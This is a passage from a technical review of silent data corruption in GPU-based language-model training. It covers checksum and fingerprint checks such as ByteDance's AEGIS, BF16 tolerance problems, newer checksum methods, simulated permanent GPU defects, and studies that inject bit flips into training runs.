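Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. The left side therefore adds up the rows of the finished product AB. The right side adds up the rows of B first and then multiplies A by the resulting column, without using AB at all. For example:

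$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of AB add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by the column of these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, which match the row sums of AB.

Now suppose a defective circuit writes 54 instead of 50. The second row of the product adds up to 97, but the right side still gives 93, so that row contains an error of 4. Column sums identify the column in the same way. The columns should add up to 62 and 72, but the second adds up to 76, so the wrong entry is at the bottom right, and subtracting 4 corrects it.

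Two errors of +4 and −4 in the same row would leave the row sum unchanged, and only the column sums would reveal them.

The test needs little arithmetic. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, while checking the row sums takes n² multiplications and about 3n² additions. For n = 4,096, the check adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic, although reading the matrices again also takes time.

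### Why BF16 rounding hides real errors

On real hardware, the two sides rarely match exactly even without a fault, because they round at different points. The test therefore needs a tolerance, and BF16 makes it hard to choose a good one.

Suppose a row of the product has 4,096 entries of about 100 each. BF16 numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so storing an entry changes it by up to 0.25. These rounding errors partly cancel, but their sum over the row is still typically about 9. An entry that is wrong by 4 would be hard to distinguish from this rounding error, and a tolerance small enough to catch it would produce constant false alarms.

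Ma and colleagues had this problem when they tried the test on their 15 faulty nodes. In BF16, the test raised false alarms on healthy nodes. They had set the tolerance with a standard formula that is valid only if the number of terms in each sum, multiplied by the relative rounding step, is at most 0.01. With 4,096 terms, this product is about 0.0005 in FP32 but 32 in BF16.

Ma and colleagues therefore ran the test on a model trained in FP32. The false alarms stopped, but the test regularly flagged errors on only one of the 15 faulty nodes. They suggest that most errors were smaller than the test's tolerance or arose outside matrix multiplication, or that the extra checking prevented some errors by reducing the load on the chips. Switching to FP32 may also have moved the work to different circuits. Some of ByteDance's defective GPUs failed in one format but not the other.

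AEGIS keeps BF16 training but sums each row before the GPU rounds its entries to BF16. The matrix units in modern GPUs multiply BF16 inputs and add the products in FP32 registers, called accumulators. The GPU rounds each finished entry to BF16 only when writing it out. FP32 has 16 more mantissa bits than BF16, so its values near 100 are 65,536 times closer together. The gain in precision is smaller than that, because summing a long row in FP32 also causes some rounding error.

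To measure the gain, Lei and colleagues recorded the normal difference between the two sides over 500 training steps without faults. They then injected errors of various sizes, using the median FP32 difference for each operation as the unit:

| Size of the injected error | Caught with BF16 sums | Caught with FP32 sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
| 100 | 62% | 100% |
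| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The FP32 version was therefore about 10,000 times as sensitive as the BF16 version. In production, every confirmed checksum detection came from the FP32 accumulators, not from sums of BF16 outputs.

When a difference exceeds the tolerance during training, AEGIS also raises the tolerance, for example by doubling it, to limit the number of calculations it has to repeat. It lowers the tolerance again after a period without such differences. But frequent errors on a GPU could raise that GPU's tolerance, leaving its smaller errors undetected for a while.

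### A checksum for attention

In attention, each token receives a weighted average of values computed from other tokens. The output is O = PV, where V holds the values and P holds the weights, with one row of weights per token. The weights in each row add up to 1, so P**1** = **1**.

In the backward pass, the GPU receives dO, the gradient for the output, and computes the gradient for the values as dV = PᵀdO. Adding up the columns on both sides gives

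$$\mathbf{1}^{\top}dV = \mathbf{1}^{\top}P^{\top}dO = (P\mathbf{1})^{\top}dO = \mathbf{1}^{\top}dO$$

So each column of dV must have the same total as the corresponding column of dO. Suppose there are two tokens with one value each. The first token uses only its own value, while the second gives weight 0.25 to the first value and 0.75 to its own. If the output gradients are 8 and 4, the value gradients are 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 9 and 0.75 × 4 = 3. Both pairs add up to 12. If a fault changes the weight 0.75 to 0.5, the second value gradient becomes 2 and the total falls to 11.

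This comparison can also catch errors in several earlier calculations. FlashAttention does not store P, which would take up too much memory for long texts. Instead, it saves one number per row in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it recalculates the underlying scores and uses the saved numbers to reconstruct P. An error in either score calculation usually produces a row of P that does not add up to 1, so the column totals no longer match.

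However, if a defect produces the same wrong score both times, the row still adds up to 1 and the test passes. The identity also omits the forward product PV and the gradients for attention's other two inputs, so errors there need a different check.

### Comparing results that training computes twice

The other main check in AEGIS uses computation that training already repeats. To save memory, large runs often discard some activations after the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. If training is deterministic, the two results must match bit for bit.

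AEGIS stores only a short fingerprint of the first result, because keeping the full result would use up the memory that recomputation saves. The fingerprint records whether the number of ones in each bit position is odd or even. AEGIS calculates a second fingerprint after the recomputation, and any difference between the two indicates an error. Unlike the checksum test, this comparison needs no tolerance. A single flipped bit always changes the fingerprint, but two flips in the same bit position of different numbers would cancel.

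The method also works for operations that have no convenient algebraic identity, such as normalization. AEGIS uses it within FlashAttention to compare the scores from the forward and backward passes.

Where training recomputes several operations in a row, AEGIS fingerprints only the last result. Lei and colleagues argue that an error in any earlier operation must change this result. It usually does, but later rounding can remove a small error from the final result while the backward pass still uses the wrong intermediate value.

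### Confirming an error in idle time

A checksum difference above the tolerance may still come from rounding, so AEGIS repeats part of the calculation before it reports an error. To avoid holding up training, it saves the row of A with the largest discrepancy and the corresponding row of the result, and checks them later. It usually doesn't need to save the matrix B, because B holds the model's weights, which are still in memory. For weight gradients, both inputs may be gone from memory before the check, so AEGIS saves one row, one column and the affected entries of the result.

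AEGIS then runs the check when the GPU would otherwise be idle. Pipeline parallelism often leaves GPUs idle, because a GPU holding one group of layers must wait for data from the GPUs before or after it. AEGIS also reserves a short period at the end of each training step for checks that did not fit into the idle time. In each check, it repeats the saved calculation and compares the bits of the two results. If they differ, it reports the GPU, and the job can return to the previous checkpoint.

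If the repeated calculation runs on the same GPU, as the design suggests, AEGIS, like Meituan's check, misses defects that produce the same error both times. Lei and colleagues report that all the faults they observed were non-deterministic, but AEGIS is much better at finding non-deterministic faults than deterministic ones.

A separate warning system partly fills this gap. It compares the checksum differences of GPUs doing the same operation in different data-parallel replicas, and flags a GPU whose difference is far larger than the others', for example a million times the 90th percentile. Of the 21 warnings that did not lead directly to a confirmed report, 11 came from GPUs on which engineers later reproduced a fault. Six came from one GPU over a month, but offline tests found nothing wrong with it. Three came from different GPUs during the warm-up at the start of training, when unusual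 values are common, and were probably false alarms.

Bit comparisons can also expose software bugs. In one case, the training framework read invalid input and wrote data outside its assigned memory, which made the two fingerprints differ even though the hardware was healthy.

On up to 1,024 GPUs, the most complete version of AEGIS made training 2.35% slower on average and 2.6% slower at worst. In production, ByteDance reduced the overhead to 0.86% by running the checksum test on only a random sample of operations. Since the overhead is roughly proportional to the sampling rate, the production system probably tested no more than about a third of the matrix multiplications.

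### Eighteen incidents on 13 GPUs

AEGIS identified 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure, such as a NaN in the loss. Any system that relies on crashes or NaNs to detect corruption would have missed the other 15.

The fingerprint comparison found 12 incidents, and the checksum tests and warnings found six. Fingerprints covered more kinds of operation, and AEGIS used the checksum test only on a sample, so these counts do not show that fingerprints are twice as effective.

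In a separate test, the team ran training ten times on each of the eight faulty machines, only two of which NVIDIA's tests identified. Three of the eight had faults in attention, three in matrix multiplication, one in normalization and one in memory. AEGIS found all eight, though none of its methods did so alone.

One of the matrix multiplication faults produced wrong entries at fixed intervals, mostly in groups of four, in an output matrix of 768 × 2,048 numbers. The engineers traced them to a single execution unit, one of the many blocks that do a GPU's arithmetic. The unit's matrix circuits gave wrong results for inputs that its ordinary arithmetic circuits processed correctly.

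Thirteen of the 18 incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the decline to the removal of faulty GPUs. This is plausible, but with so few incidents, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 10% of the time even if the rate had not changed. Repeated incidents on the same GPU weaken the evidence further.

All 18 incidents were reproducible on the GPUs where they had occurred, so they came from lasting defects. Errors took from seconds to days to recur. Adept almost never had to wait more than 10,000 seconds (just under three hours) for an error, but a test of that length could miss some of ByteDance's defective GPUs.

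AEGIS can also catch a transient fault, because a healthy GPU would give the right answer when it repeated the calculation. If there were no transient faults among the incidents it could detect, their rate was below one per 12 million GPU-hours, with 95% confidence. The rate of all transient faults could be higher because of the sampling.

To find errors that AEGIS had missed, ByteDance periodically repeated whole training jobs and compared the losses, and it also investigated crashes and NaNs. These searches found one more faulty GPU. Its error occurred outside the main Transformer layers, in a part of the model that AEGIS did not check. Finding only one miss suggests good coverage, but repeating a job would not necessarily have triggered a rare fault again.

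ByteDance found no corruption in communication between GPUs. Lei and colleagues suggest that network links have better error detection than arithmetic circuits. But the checks in AEGIS mainly compare calculations within one GPU, so they would not necessarily detect a gradient that changed on its way to another machine, as happened at Adept.

The system appears to be worth its overhead, which was 0.86% of 35 million GPU-hours. That is about 300,000 GPU-hours, or 17,000 per incident. A job with 10,000 GPUs uses 17,000 GPU-hours in 1.7 hours, whereas Google sometimes spent many hours just looking for a faulty machine.

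### A memory error that ECC missed

On one of the eight machines, a bit stored in a GPU flipped between the forward and backward passes without triggering ECC. AEGIS detected the error because the recomputed result had a different fingerprint.

This case conflicts with what Zheng and colleagues reported at the same conference. They state that ECC protects the memory in ByteDance's machines and that memory was not a source of SDC. The two papers share six authors, but they may describe different groups of GPUs.

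Lei and colleagues suspect that ECC failed. The bit could also have changed while ECC wasn't protecting it, either before the GPU calculated the check bits or after it compared them. In that case, the memory could have been working correctly.

A recurring fault on one GPU makes a real memory defect more likely. The vendor's diagnostic tool had flagged the GPU for a memory fault, but after a restart the GPU passed every offline test. A month later, AEGIS detected corruption on it again, and the diagnostic tool reported the same fault. The paper does not say whether this was the GPU with the flipped bit. Either way, memory probably causes some SDC at ByteDance, though much less than arithmetic circuits do. The case also shows that passing tests after a restart is weak evidence that a GPU is fixed.

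Of the faults AEGIS found, the flipped bit in memory is the most similar to a bit-flip attack, but it changed a temporary intermediate result rather than one of the model's weights.

### Incidents per GPU-hour

Dividing 35 million GPU-hours by 18 incidents gives one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Llama 3's six interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs correspond to one per 3.5 million. If H is the number of GPU-hours per incident, a job with N GPUs can expect one every

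$$T = \frac{H}{N}\ \text{hours}$$

| What is counted | GPU-hours per case | Time between cases on 10,000 GPUs | On 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents found by AEGIS | 1.9 million | 8 days | 19 hours |
| Faulty GPUs found by AEGIS | 2.7 million | 11 days | 27 hours |
| Llama 3 interruptions | 3.5 million | About 2 weeks | 35 hours |

The difference between the AEGIS and Llama 3 rates could be due to chance. Even if all incidents were independent, AEGIS's 18 would be compatible with a true rate between one per 1.2 million and one per 3.3 million GPU-hours, and Llama 3's six with a rate between one per 1.6 million and one per 9.4 million.

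The two counts also measure different things. All six of Meta's cases stopped the job, but only three of ByteDance's 18 caused a visible failure. ByteDance's rate of visible failures was one per 12 million GPU-hours, less than a third of Meta's, perhaps because AEGIS found defective GPUs before they caused such failures. If visible failures were a sixth of all incidents at Meta too, the Llama 3 run would have had about 36 incidents, or one every day and a half.

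Counting faulty devices avoids giving extra weight to a GPU that fails repeatedly. Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs had an interruption from numerical problems or SDC roughly every 1.5 million GPU-hours, but a new faulty node only every 8 million. AEGIS found new faulty GPUs three times as often as Meta found new faulty nodes, which is expected because AEGIS does not wait for an interruption.

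All these figures are minimum rates for the fleets they come from, but not for every cluster, because another company's accelerators could be more or less reliable. Meta counted only interruptions. AEGIS tested only a sample of the matrix multiplications, didn't check some simpler operations, and could miss an error that repeated exactly. The GPUs it ran on had also already passed strict stress tests, and engineers kept removing faulty ones from the fleet.

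### Newer checksum methods

Other researchers have tried to set the tolerance more precisely. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) calculates it from the mean, maximum and minimum of each row in the two matrices. In the paper's BF16 tests, the resulting tolerances were 48 to 158 times the actual rounding differences, compared with 300 to 4,233 times for an earlier method. V-ABFT produced no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) also addresses false alarms in BF16 and the errors that such a test misses.

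Gao and colleagues independently confirm that checking before the final rounding works better, and they estimate that it makes the test about 1,000 times finer. On fairly small BF16 matrices, their method caught every flip in the top four exponent bits but at most 20% of flips in the lowest exponent bit, such as the one that turns 0.5 into 1.0.

The test was less sensitive for larger matrices because more rounding errors accumulated. With one type of data, it caught 73% of flips in the third-lowest exponent bit for small matrices and none for matrices of 4,096 × 4,096. On Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the protected multiplication took about 12% longer on average. This figure is not directly comparable with AEGIS's overhead, which is a share of the whole training step.

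Checking the accumulators usually requires changes to the multiplication program, but chip makers' libraries are often closed-source. Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, avoid changing the program by having the library output an FP32 result, which they check before rounding it to BF16. Their method, FP-Sketch, can also locate and repair several errors in one product.

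It does this with weighted sums. In the 2 × 2 example, the only error was +4 in row 2, so the plain sum of the errors is 4. Multiplying each error by its row number before adding gives 8, and 8 / 4 = 2 is the row. With several errors, this ratio is meaningless, so FP-Sketch randomly divides the rows and columns into groups. Two errors then rarely fall into the same combination of groups, and a separate ratio for each combination can locate them. The method recalculates each suspected entry and corrects it only if the stored value is wrong.

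FP-Sketch has an advantage once a matrix product contains two errors, because ordinary row and column sums then flag two rows and two columns, which leaves four possible positions. In a test with 80 errors, two per product, ordinary checksums located 2 and FP-Sketch located all 80.

Napolean and colleagues also found that flipping a bit in the finished result, as many studies do to simulate faults, is too easy a test. When they instead flipped a bit in an accumulator partway through the multiplication, the final error was often only 2% to 9% of a typical entry, because the running total was still small when the bit flipped. FP-Sketch, set up for errors of typical size, repaired only 55% of these faults. After they adjusted it for smaller errors, it repaired 78 of 80 new faults with BF16 inputs and all 80 with FP16.

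They also tested the method on Llama-2-7B, an older language model from Meta, while it was processing text. Flipping 2,048 bits in finished results raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 7.46 to 7.70. FP-Sketch repaired 2,047 of the errors and brought the perplexity back to 7.46.

The basic check is slow for routine use in training. On an NVIDIA H100, it took between 25% and 225% as long as the multiplication it protected. Locating an error took as long as 15 to 30 multiplications, so repeating the multiplication would be a faster repair. Knowing the position is mainly useful for diagnosis, because errors that keep appearing at the same place in the output suggest a particular defective circuit, like the one ByteDance found from its regular pattern of errors.

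FP-Sketch cannot check the attention scores inside FlashAttention, because the GPU never stores the full score matrix. ATTNChecker, a checksum tool from 2025, is designed for attention and focuses on extreme values. FP-Sketch also recalculates suspected entries on the same GPU, so it can miss the same errors as AEGIS.

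## Simulated permanent defects in NVIDIA GPUs

Simulation lets researchers place a defect anywhere in a chip and run the same work with and without it, which real faulty GPUs do not allow. NVIDIA engineers and university researchers have published two such studies. Tung and colleagues simulated the logic gates of a data-center GPU to find which wrong values a permanent defect produces. Tyagi and colleagues injected similar error patterns into 7,664 training runs of small language models. Six people worked on both studies, so they are not independent checks on each other.

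### The wrong values a stuck wire produces

To keep the simulation manageable, Tung and colleagues used a version of the GPU with two streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do the calculating, instead of the more than one hundred in a full-size data-center GPU. In each simulation they fixed one wire at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small test programs, and compared the output with that of a fault-free run. The programs added and multiplied numbers or matrices in several formats.

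After more than three million simulator hours, they had about 25,000 cases of SDC and 28,000 in which the program hung or the hardware reported an error. The SDC cases contained about 600 million wrong values:

| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.31% |
| NaN or infinity | 1.01% |

The zeros came mainly from defects in the control logic, which determines which calculations run and where their results go. If a calculation never runs, the output memory keeps its old contents, which in these tests were zeros. In training, that memory could instead hold numbers from an earlier operation, so exact zeros may be less common.

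The percentages are also shares of output values, not of defects. A control defect often corrupted 20% to 75% of a multiprocessor's output, while a defect in an arithmetic unit usually corrupted much less. But arithmetic units take up most of the chip's area, so they contain most of the possible defects.

Among the ordinary wrong numbers, fewer than 40% differed from the correct value in just one bit. Tung and colleagues cite 72% to 98% for Alibaba's faulty CPUs. The low mantissa bits flipped most often and the exponent bits least often, as on Alibaba's CPUs. Tung and colleagues attribute this to the simpler circuits that handle exponents. Many of these errors might do little harm in BF16 training, because rounding the FP32 result to BF16 discards the lowest 16 mantissa bits.

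The errors also formed regular patterns. A GPU runs threads in parallel groups of 32 that share circuits, so one defect can affect several threads in the same way. Defects in the matrix units produced patterns that repeated every 16 positions in the output, and defects in the ordinary arithmetic units produced FP32 errors that repeated every four. ByteDance also found wrong entries at fixed intervals on a real GPU.

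### Why random bit flips are a poor model of a defect

Many simulations flip a random bit in a random value. In BF16, half of these flips hit the exponent, and one in 16 hits its top bit, which makes a small number enormous. The defects that Tung and colleagues simulated more often produced a zero or a number with wrong low-order digits. Random flips therefore probably cause too many dramatic failures and too few plausible wrong numbers.

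Treating errors as independent can also understate their combined effect. If n values each have an error of about ε with a random sign, the errors partly cancel and their sum is typically about ε√n. If a defect instead pushes all n values in the same direction, the sum is about εn, which is 64 times as large for 4,096 values.

Tung and colleagues recommend that simulations sample the type of error, the number of flipped bits and their positions from measured frequencies, and space the errors at measured intervals. Their measurements cover only wires stuck at 0 or 1, because commercial simulation tools generally do not support more realistic defects. They argue that a slow or short-circuited wire would produce similar patterns, since its errors pass through the same circuits on the way to the output. This is plausible, but it does not establish how often such a defect would cause an error.

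### How the training simulation works

Tyagi and colleagues recorded calculations from a training job and replayed them on a simulated GPU with stuck wires, which produced more than 6,000 error patterns. One defect in a matrix unit corrupted 3 × 3 patches of numbers and flipped the same bit in each number. A defect in an ordinary arithmetic unit left most results correct but occasionally produced a huge value. A defect in a cache corrupted an entire row of a matrix.

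Simulating a whole training run in this detail would take far too long, so the team trained on 16 real, healthy H100 GPUs and had the software insert the errors. Seven settings describe each fault:

| Setting | During a run |
|---|---|
| Which GPU is faulty | Fixed |
| Step at which the fault begins | Fixed |
| Error rate | Fixed |
| Affected layer | Chosen at random for each error |
| Affected result: activations, input gradients or weight gradients | Chosen at random for each error |
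| Share of values corrupted | Drawn from the recorded patterns |
| Bits flipped | Drawn from the recorded patterns |

The error rate, r, is the probability that the faulty GPU makes an error in a given step. A rate of 1 represents a defect that causes an error in every step, and a low rate represents an intermittent fault. On average, the GPU makes errors in rn out of n steps.

The faults began at step 2,571, 5,142 or 7,713. The even spacing suggests that a run lasted about 10,300 steps. If so, a fault that began at step 2,571 would cause about eight errors at a rate of 0.1%, 77 at 1% and 386 at 5%.

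This method is more realistic than flipping random bits, but it differs from a real defect in several ways. The software corrupts one small block of one matrix in each affected step, whereas a real stuck wire could affect every calculation that passes through it, many times per step. The method also gives single-bit flips extra weight, although Tung and colleagues found they were a minority. Finally, it draws a new bit pattern for every error, while the flips on Alibaba's CPUs tended to recur at the same positions.

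### Most runs ended normally

The team trained 4,681 models with 124 million parameters and 2,983 with 355 million, using the GPT-2 design that OpenAI published in 2019. They measured the result by perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{average loss}}$$

The fault-free model had a perplexity of 28.54. Tyagi and colleagues counted a run as unchanged if its final perplexity was within 1% of this, because repeated fault-free runs varied by up to that much. Between 57% and 76% of the runs were unchanged, depending on the number format and model size. These percentages depend on which faults and error rates the researchers simulated, so they are not the odds that a defective GPU in a data center will leave a model unaffected.

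Faults that were active in up to 1% of steps had no detectable effect on perplexity. Damage first appeared at 5%. Even when errors occurred in every step, the median FP16 run ended with a nearly normal perplexity of 28.58, but the worst 5% of runs ended at 192 or higher. Damage also varied across Amazon's real nodes, where Node 11 made errors constantly but did little harm, while Node 6 rarely made errors but ruined two models.

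The 1% limit may not hold for larger runs. In a run of a million steps, a 1% error rate would corrupt 10,000 steps instead of 77. But the faulty GPU would be one of thousands rather than one of 16, so averaging would shrink its finite errors much more.

Faults that began earlier did more harm. Tyagi and colleagues attribute this to the model not having settled into a stable region early in training. But if the runs lasted about 10,300 steps, a fault that began at step 2,571 was also active three times as long as one that began at step 7,713, so the comparison does not separate early sensitivity from longer exposure. Other evidence supports early sensitivity, including Amazon's finding that much of the risk at a high learning rate came during the warm-up. None of the simulated faults began in roughly the first quarter of the run, so they probably missed the most sensitive period.

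Both models are tiny by current standards and were trained only on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their small size made thousands of complete runs practical, but it leaves the effect of model size unclear. In FP16, perplexity changed without a crash in 13.8% of runs with the larger model and 11.0% with the smaller one. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, though one of Amazon's nodes also caused problems only when it trained a wider model.

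### Four failure modes

Tyagi and colleagues group the affected runs into four failure modes:

| Failure mode | Loss curve | NaNs in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spike-and-recover | Isolated spikes, then back to normal | Occasional |
| Spike-and-degrade | Rises and does not recover | Frequent |
| Silent degradation | Smooth, but settles above normal | None |
| Gradual drift | Looks normal while the weights move away from the fault-free weights | None |

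Whether training recovers or degrades depends on a standard safeguard called loss scaling. Very small gradients can round to zero in a 16-bit format, so the software multiplies the loss by a large number, the loss scale, which enlarges all the gradients by the same factor. It divides the gradients by that factor before updating the weights. If the loss becomes NaN or infinite, the software skips the update and halves the scale. Sixteen halvings reduce a scale of 65,536 to 1.

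Training recovers after an occasional NaN, and the software can gradually raise the loss scale again. When NaNs come too often, the loss scale collapses, small gradients round to zero and the software skips many updates, so training can no longer recover. An experiment that injects a single error and waits for the loss to recover cannot reveal this failure.

Silent degradation is the hardest of the four to recognize in practice, because developers of a large model have no fault-free loss curve to compare with its loss curve.

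### Wrong activations did more harm than wrong weight gradients

In simulations at matched fault rates, errors in weight gradients had little effect on perplexity, even though these gradients are used directly to update the model. About 60% of runs crashed when the errors were instead in activations or input gradients (G_X, which each layer passes to the one before).

Tyagi and colleagues argue that averaging over 16 GPUs reduces an error in one GPU's weight gradient to a sixteenth of its size, and that the optimizer's running averages spread the remainder over several steps. They argue that this averaging doesn't reduce the other errors because those occur before the GPUs exchange anything.

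That explanation is incomplete. In data-parallel training, a wrong activation can change the weights only through the faulty GPU's weight gradients, which enter the same average. How far the error spreads probably matters more. In Y = XW, one wrong number in X affects a whole row of Y, and later layers spread the error further. In the backward pass, the same number also affects a whole row of the weight gradient. An error in a finished weight gradient affects only one weight.

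Adam also limits what a huge weight gradient can do. It divides the running average of the gradients by the square root of the running average of their squares. If a single gradient g is far larger than all the earlier ones, the size of the update, in units of the learning rate, is about

$$\frac{(1-\beta_1)\,|g|}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)\,g^2}} = \frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}$$

where β₁ and β₂ set the lengths of the two averages. The g cancels, so the size of the error no longer matters. With β₁ at 0.9 and β₂ at 0.95, the weight moves by 0.45 times the learning rate in that step. With β₂ at 0.999, it moves by 3.2 times the learning rate, which may be part of the reason why Amazon's faulty nodes did worse at that setting.

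### Which number format is most resilient

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format, followed by BF16 and FP16. But their results for the smaller model show that the order depends on the measure:

| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Changed by more than 1% | Crashed | Changed, as a share of runs that did not crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% | 13% |
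| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% | 1% |

The ranking is based on how widely perplexity varied, which leaves out the runs that crashed. FP8 looks best because nearly every seriously damaged run crashed and dropped out of the comparison. FP16 runs were the most likely to finish with a normal model, while FP8 runs were the least likely to produce a damaged model that went unnoticed, though many more of them crashed. A crash is usually less harmful than unnoticed damage, because engineers can see it and go back to a checkpoint.

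The paper gives contradictory explanations for this pattern. It first attributes BF16's crashes to a narrower range than FP16's, but elsewhere correctly states that BF16 has the same range as FP32, which is far wider than FP16's.

The number of exponent bits explains the difference between FP16 and BF16 better. As *RangeGuard* (2026) shows for BF16, flipping exponent bit p, counted from 0, multiplies or divides an ordinary number by

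$$2^{2^p}$$

An error in the top exponent bit changes a value by a factor of 2¹²⁸ in BF16 (exponent bit 7), but only 65,536 in FP16 (exponent bit 4). A BF16 error can therefore easily grow to infinity and crash the run, while an FP16 result is often wrong but finite, so training can continue with a damaged model.

FP8 has no more exponent bits than FP16, so the number of exponent bits does not explain why FP8 crashed most. One possible reason, which the experiments did not test, is that FP8 training rescales each matrix to fit its largest values into the format's narrow range. A single huge wrong value could then push all the correct ones toward zero.

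Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped bits in trained models as the models answered questions, and also found FP16 more resilient than BF16. FP32 fell between the two, and integers, which have no exponent, were the most resilient. In FP16, flipping the top exponent bit cut one model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions to 62.8%, while flips in any other position left it above 80%.

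Huang and colleagues suggest using 8-bit integers for the most vulnerable multiplications. On a science test, this raised the model's accuracy from 81.8% to 83.0% when there was a fault, but lowered it from 85.2% to 84.4% when there wasn't. The change would therefore raise overall accuracy only if faults affected at least 39% of the answers.

On a real chip, the format also determines whether a defect causes errors. The simulation used the same error rates for every format, but the four ByteDance GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication all gave correct results in BF16 and FP16. For GPUs like these, choosing a format that avoids the defective circuit would matter more than the format's sensitivity to flipped bits.

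### Whether drift makes a model worse

Tyagi and colleagues measured the distance between the weights of faulty and fault-free models. The distance stayed close to zero at error rates up to 0.5%, but kept growing at rates of 1% and above, even when the loss looked normal. On Amazon's nodes, much rarer errors made the weights start to drift. The difference may be due to timing. Amazon's nodes could make errors from the first step, and Kwok and colleagues found that small changes matter much less later in training.

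Studies disagree about whether the drift does any harm. Tyagi and colleagues tested some of the larger BF16 models on the Children's Book Test, where a model picks the missing word in a passage from a children's book, and the Winograd Schema Challenge, where it works out what a pronoun refers to. Models that had drifted or had recovered from spikes were less accurate than fault-free ones, although their perplexity was nearly normal. Tyagi and colleagues conclude that permanent faults can damage a model in ways that perplexity does not reveal. At Amazon, Ma and colleagues found that most faulty nodes changed a fine-tuned model's answers about as much as a new random seed did, and did not consistently make them worse.

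To support their conclusion, Tyagi and colleagues would need to show that the faulty models differed more from a fault-free model than fault-free models with different seeds differ from each other. They repeated fault-free runs to set the 1% limit for perplexity, but describe no such comparison for the weights or the two language tests. The perplexity of the repeated runs varied, so their weights must have differed too.

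Distance between weights is a poor measure of harm. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, moves the model's weights some distance without changing the function it computes. Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between two networks does not reliably indicate whether they are in different valleys of the loss.

The Winograd result is especially weak. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained language models of five sizes, with ten seeds each. The largest had 410 million parameters, slightly more than the larger GPT-2 model. All of them trained on far more text than WikiText contains, but all scored about as well as random guessing on the Winograd test. A GPT-2 model trained only on WikiText is unlikely to do better, so a small difference in its score is probably noise.

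On two other tests, van der Wal and colleagues found that models with different seeds had similar accuracy but often gave different answers, with agreement about halfway between chance and perfect. Only two of the 50 models had unusual accuracy for their size, and they were the only two whose loss had spiked in training. This overlap makes it more plausible that a run can recover from a spike and still end with a different level of skill, but it does not show that gradual drift is harmful.

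Drift alone shows that something changed the training run, but not that the model got worse. The lower scores on the Children's Book Test are better evidence of harm, but they are inconclusive without a measure of the normal variation between seeds. A persistent defect could do more harm than a new seed because its errors can repeatedly push the weights in the same direction.

### What NaN checks catch

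Tyagi and colleagues also trained models with the NaN check on the loss switched off. In FP16, most of the affected runs crashed or diverged at error rates of 5% and above. With the check on, the most common problem was a spike followed by recovery. The check also reduced crashes in BF16 and FP8.

The check was less effective against wrong numbers that stayed finite. Some FP16 runs that did not diverge ended with a perplexity about 600% above normal, and some BF16 runs ended about 400% above. The check made such results rarer in both formats, but extreme cases remained in FP16. In FP8, the runs that did not diverge had a perplexity within 1% of normal with or without the check.

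A NaN check could catch more than 1% of defects, even though only 1% of the wrong values that Tung and colleagues recorded were NaN or infinite. One defect can corrupt many values, and a single NaN among them may reach the loss. If each wrong value had an independent 1% chance of being NaN or infinite, a defect that corrupted 100 values would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Later calculations can also turn a huge number into infinity.

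When a NaN appears, looking for a faulty GPU is more useful than skipping the step. In FP16, the smaller model's loss became NaN or infinite in 14.6% of runs. About 60% of those runs still finished, but with worse perplexity, and they made up roughly four out of five of the FP16 runs whose perplexity changed without a crash. Engineers could have found the fault before most of this damage by investigating the first NaN. Skipping the affected steps leaves the defective GPU in the cluster, and on one of Amazon's nodes the run diverged anyway.

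## Bit flips injected into training runs

Tyagi and colleagues took their error patterns from simulated hardware and had each defect cause repeated errors. In most other injection studies, researchers choose which bits to flip and usually flip each one only once. These flips are less like real defects, but they let researchers compare the effects of errors in different bits, calculations or parts of the training step.

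### Lasting damage from one-off errors

In *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators*, a University of Chicago dissertation, Yi He (2023) describes an early study of this kind with more than 2.9 million experiments. The researchers used NVDLA, an AI chip design published by NVIDIA, to work out which numbers would be wrong if one bit in the chip's logic flipped for a single clock cycle. They then inserted those wrong numbers while training neural networks on Google's TPUs. Most of the networks processed images, and one was a Transformer for translation.

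Between 82% and 90% of the runs, depending on the network, ended with roughly normal accuracy. The failures in the other runs often involved either Adam's running averages or the moving variance, a running average that some image networks use to rescale activations at test time.

| Failure | What happens | Quantity that becomes huge |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate NaN or infinity | Appears in the same step or the next | |
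| Delayed NaN or infinity | Appears within about two steps | Moving variance |
| Slow degradation | Training accuracy falls over 10 to 100 steps and stays low | Adam's averages |
| Sharp, then slow degradation | The same, after a sudden initial drop | Adam's averages |
| Sharp degradation | Accuracy drops almost at once and stays low | Moving variance |
| Low test accuracy | Training looks normal, but the network does badly on new data | Moving variance |

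In Yi He's experiments, when a one-off error disrupted training through Adam's averages, accuracy was still low after twice the normal number of steps in every network except the Transformer. This is an exception to what Tyagi and colleagues argue, that experiments with one-off errors can reveal only the mildest of their four failure modes, a spike followed by recovery. Slow degradation later also appeared in real data centers, where engineers traced it to intermittent hardware faults.

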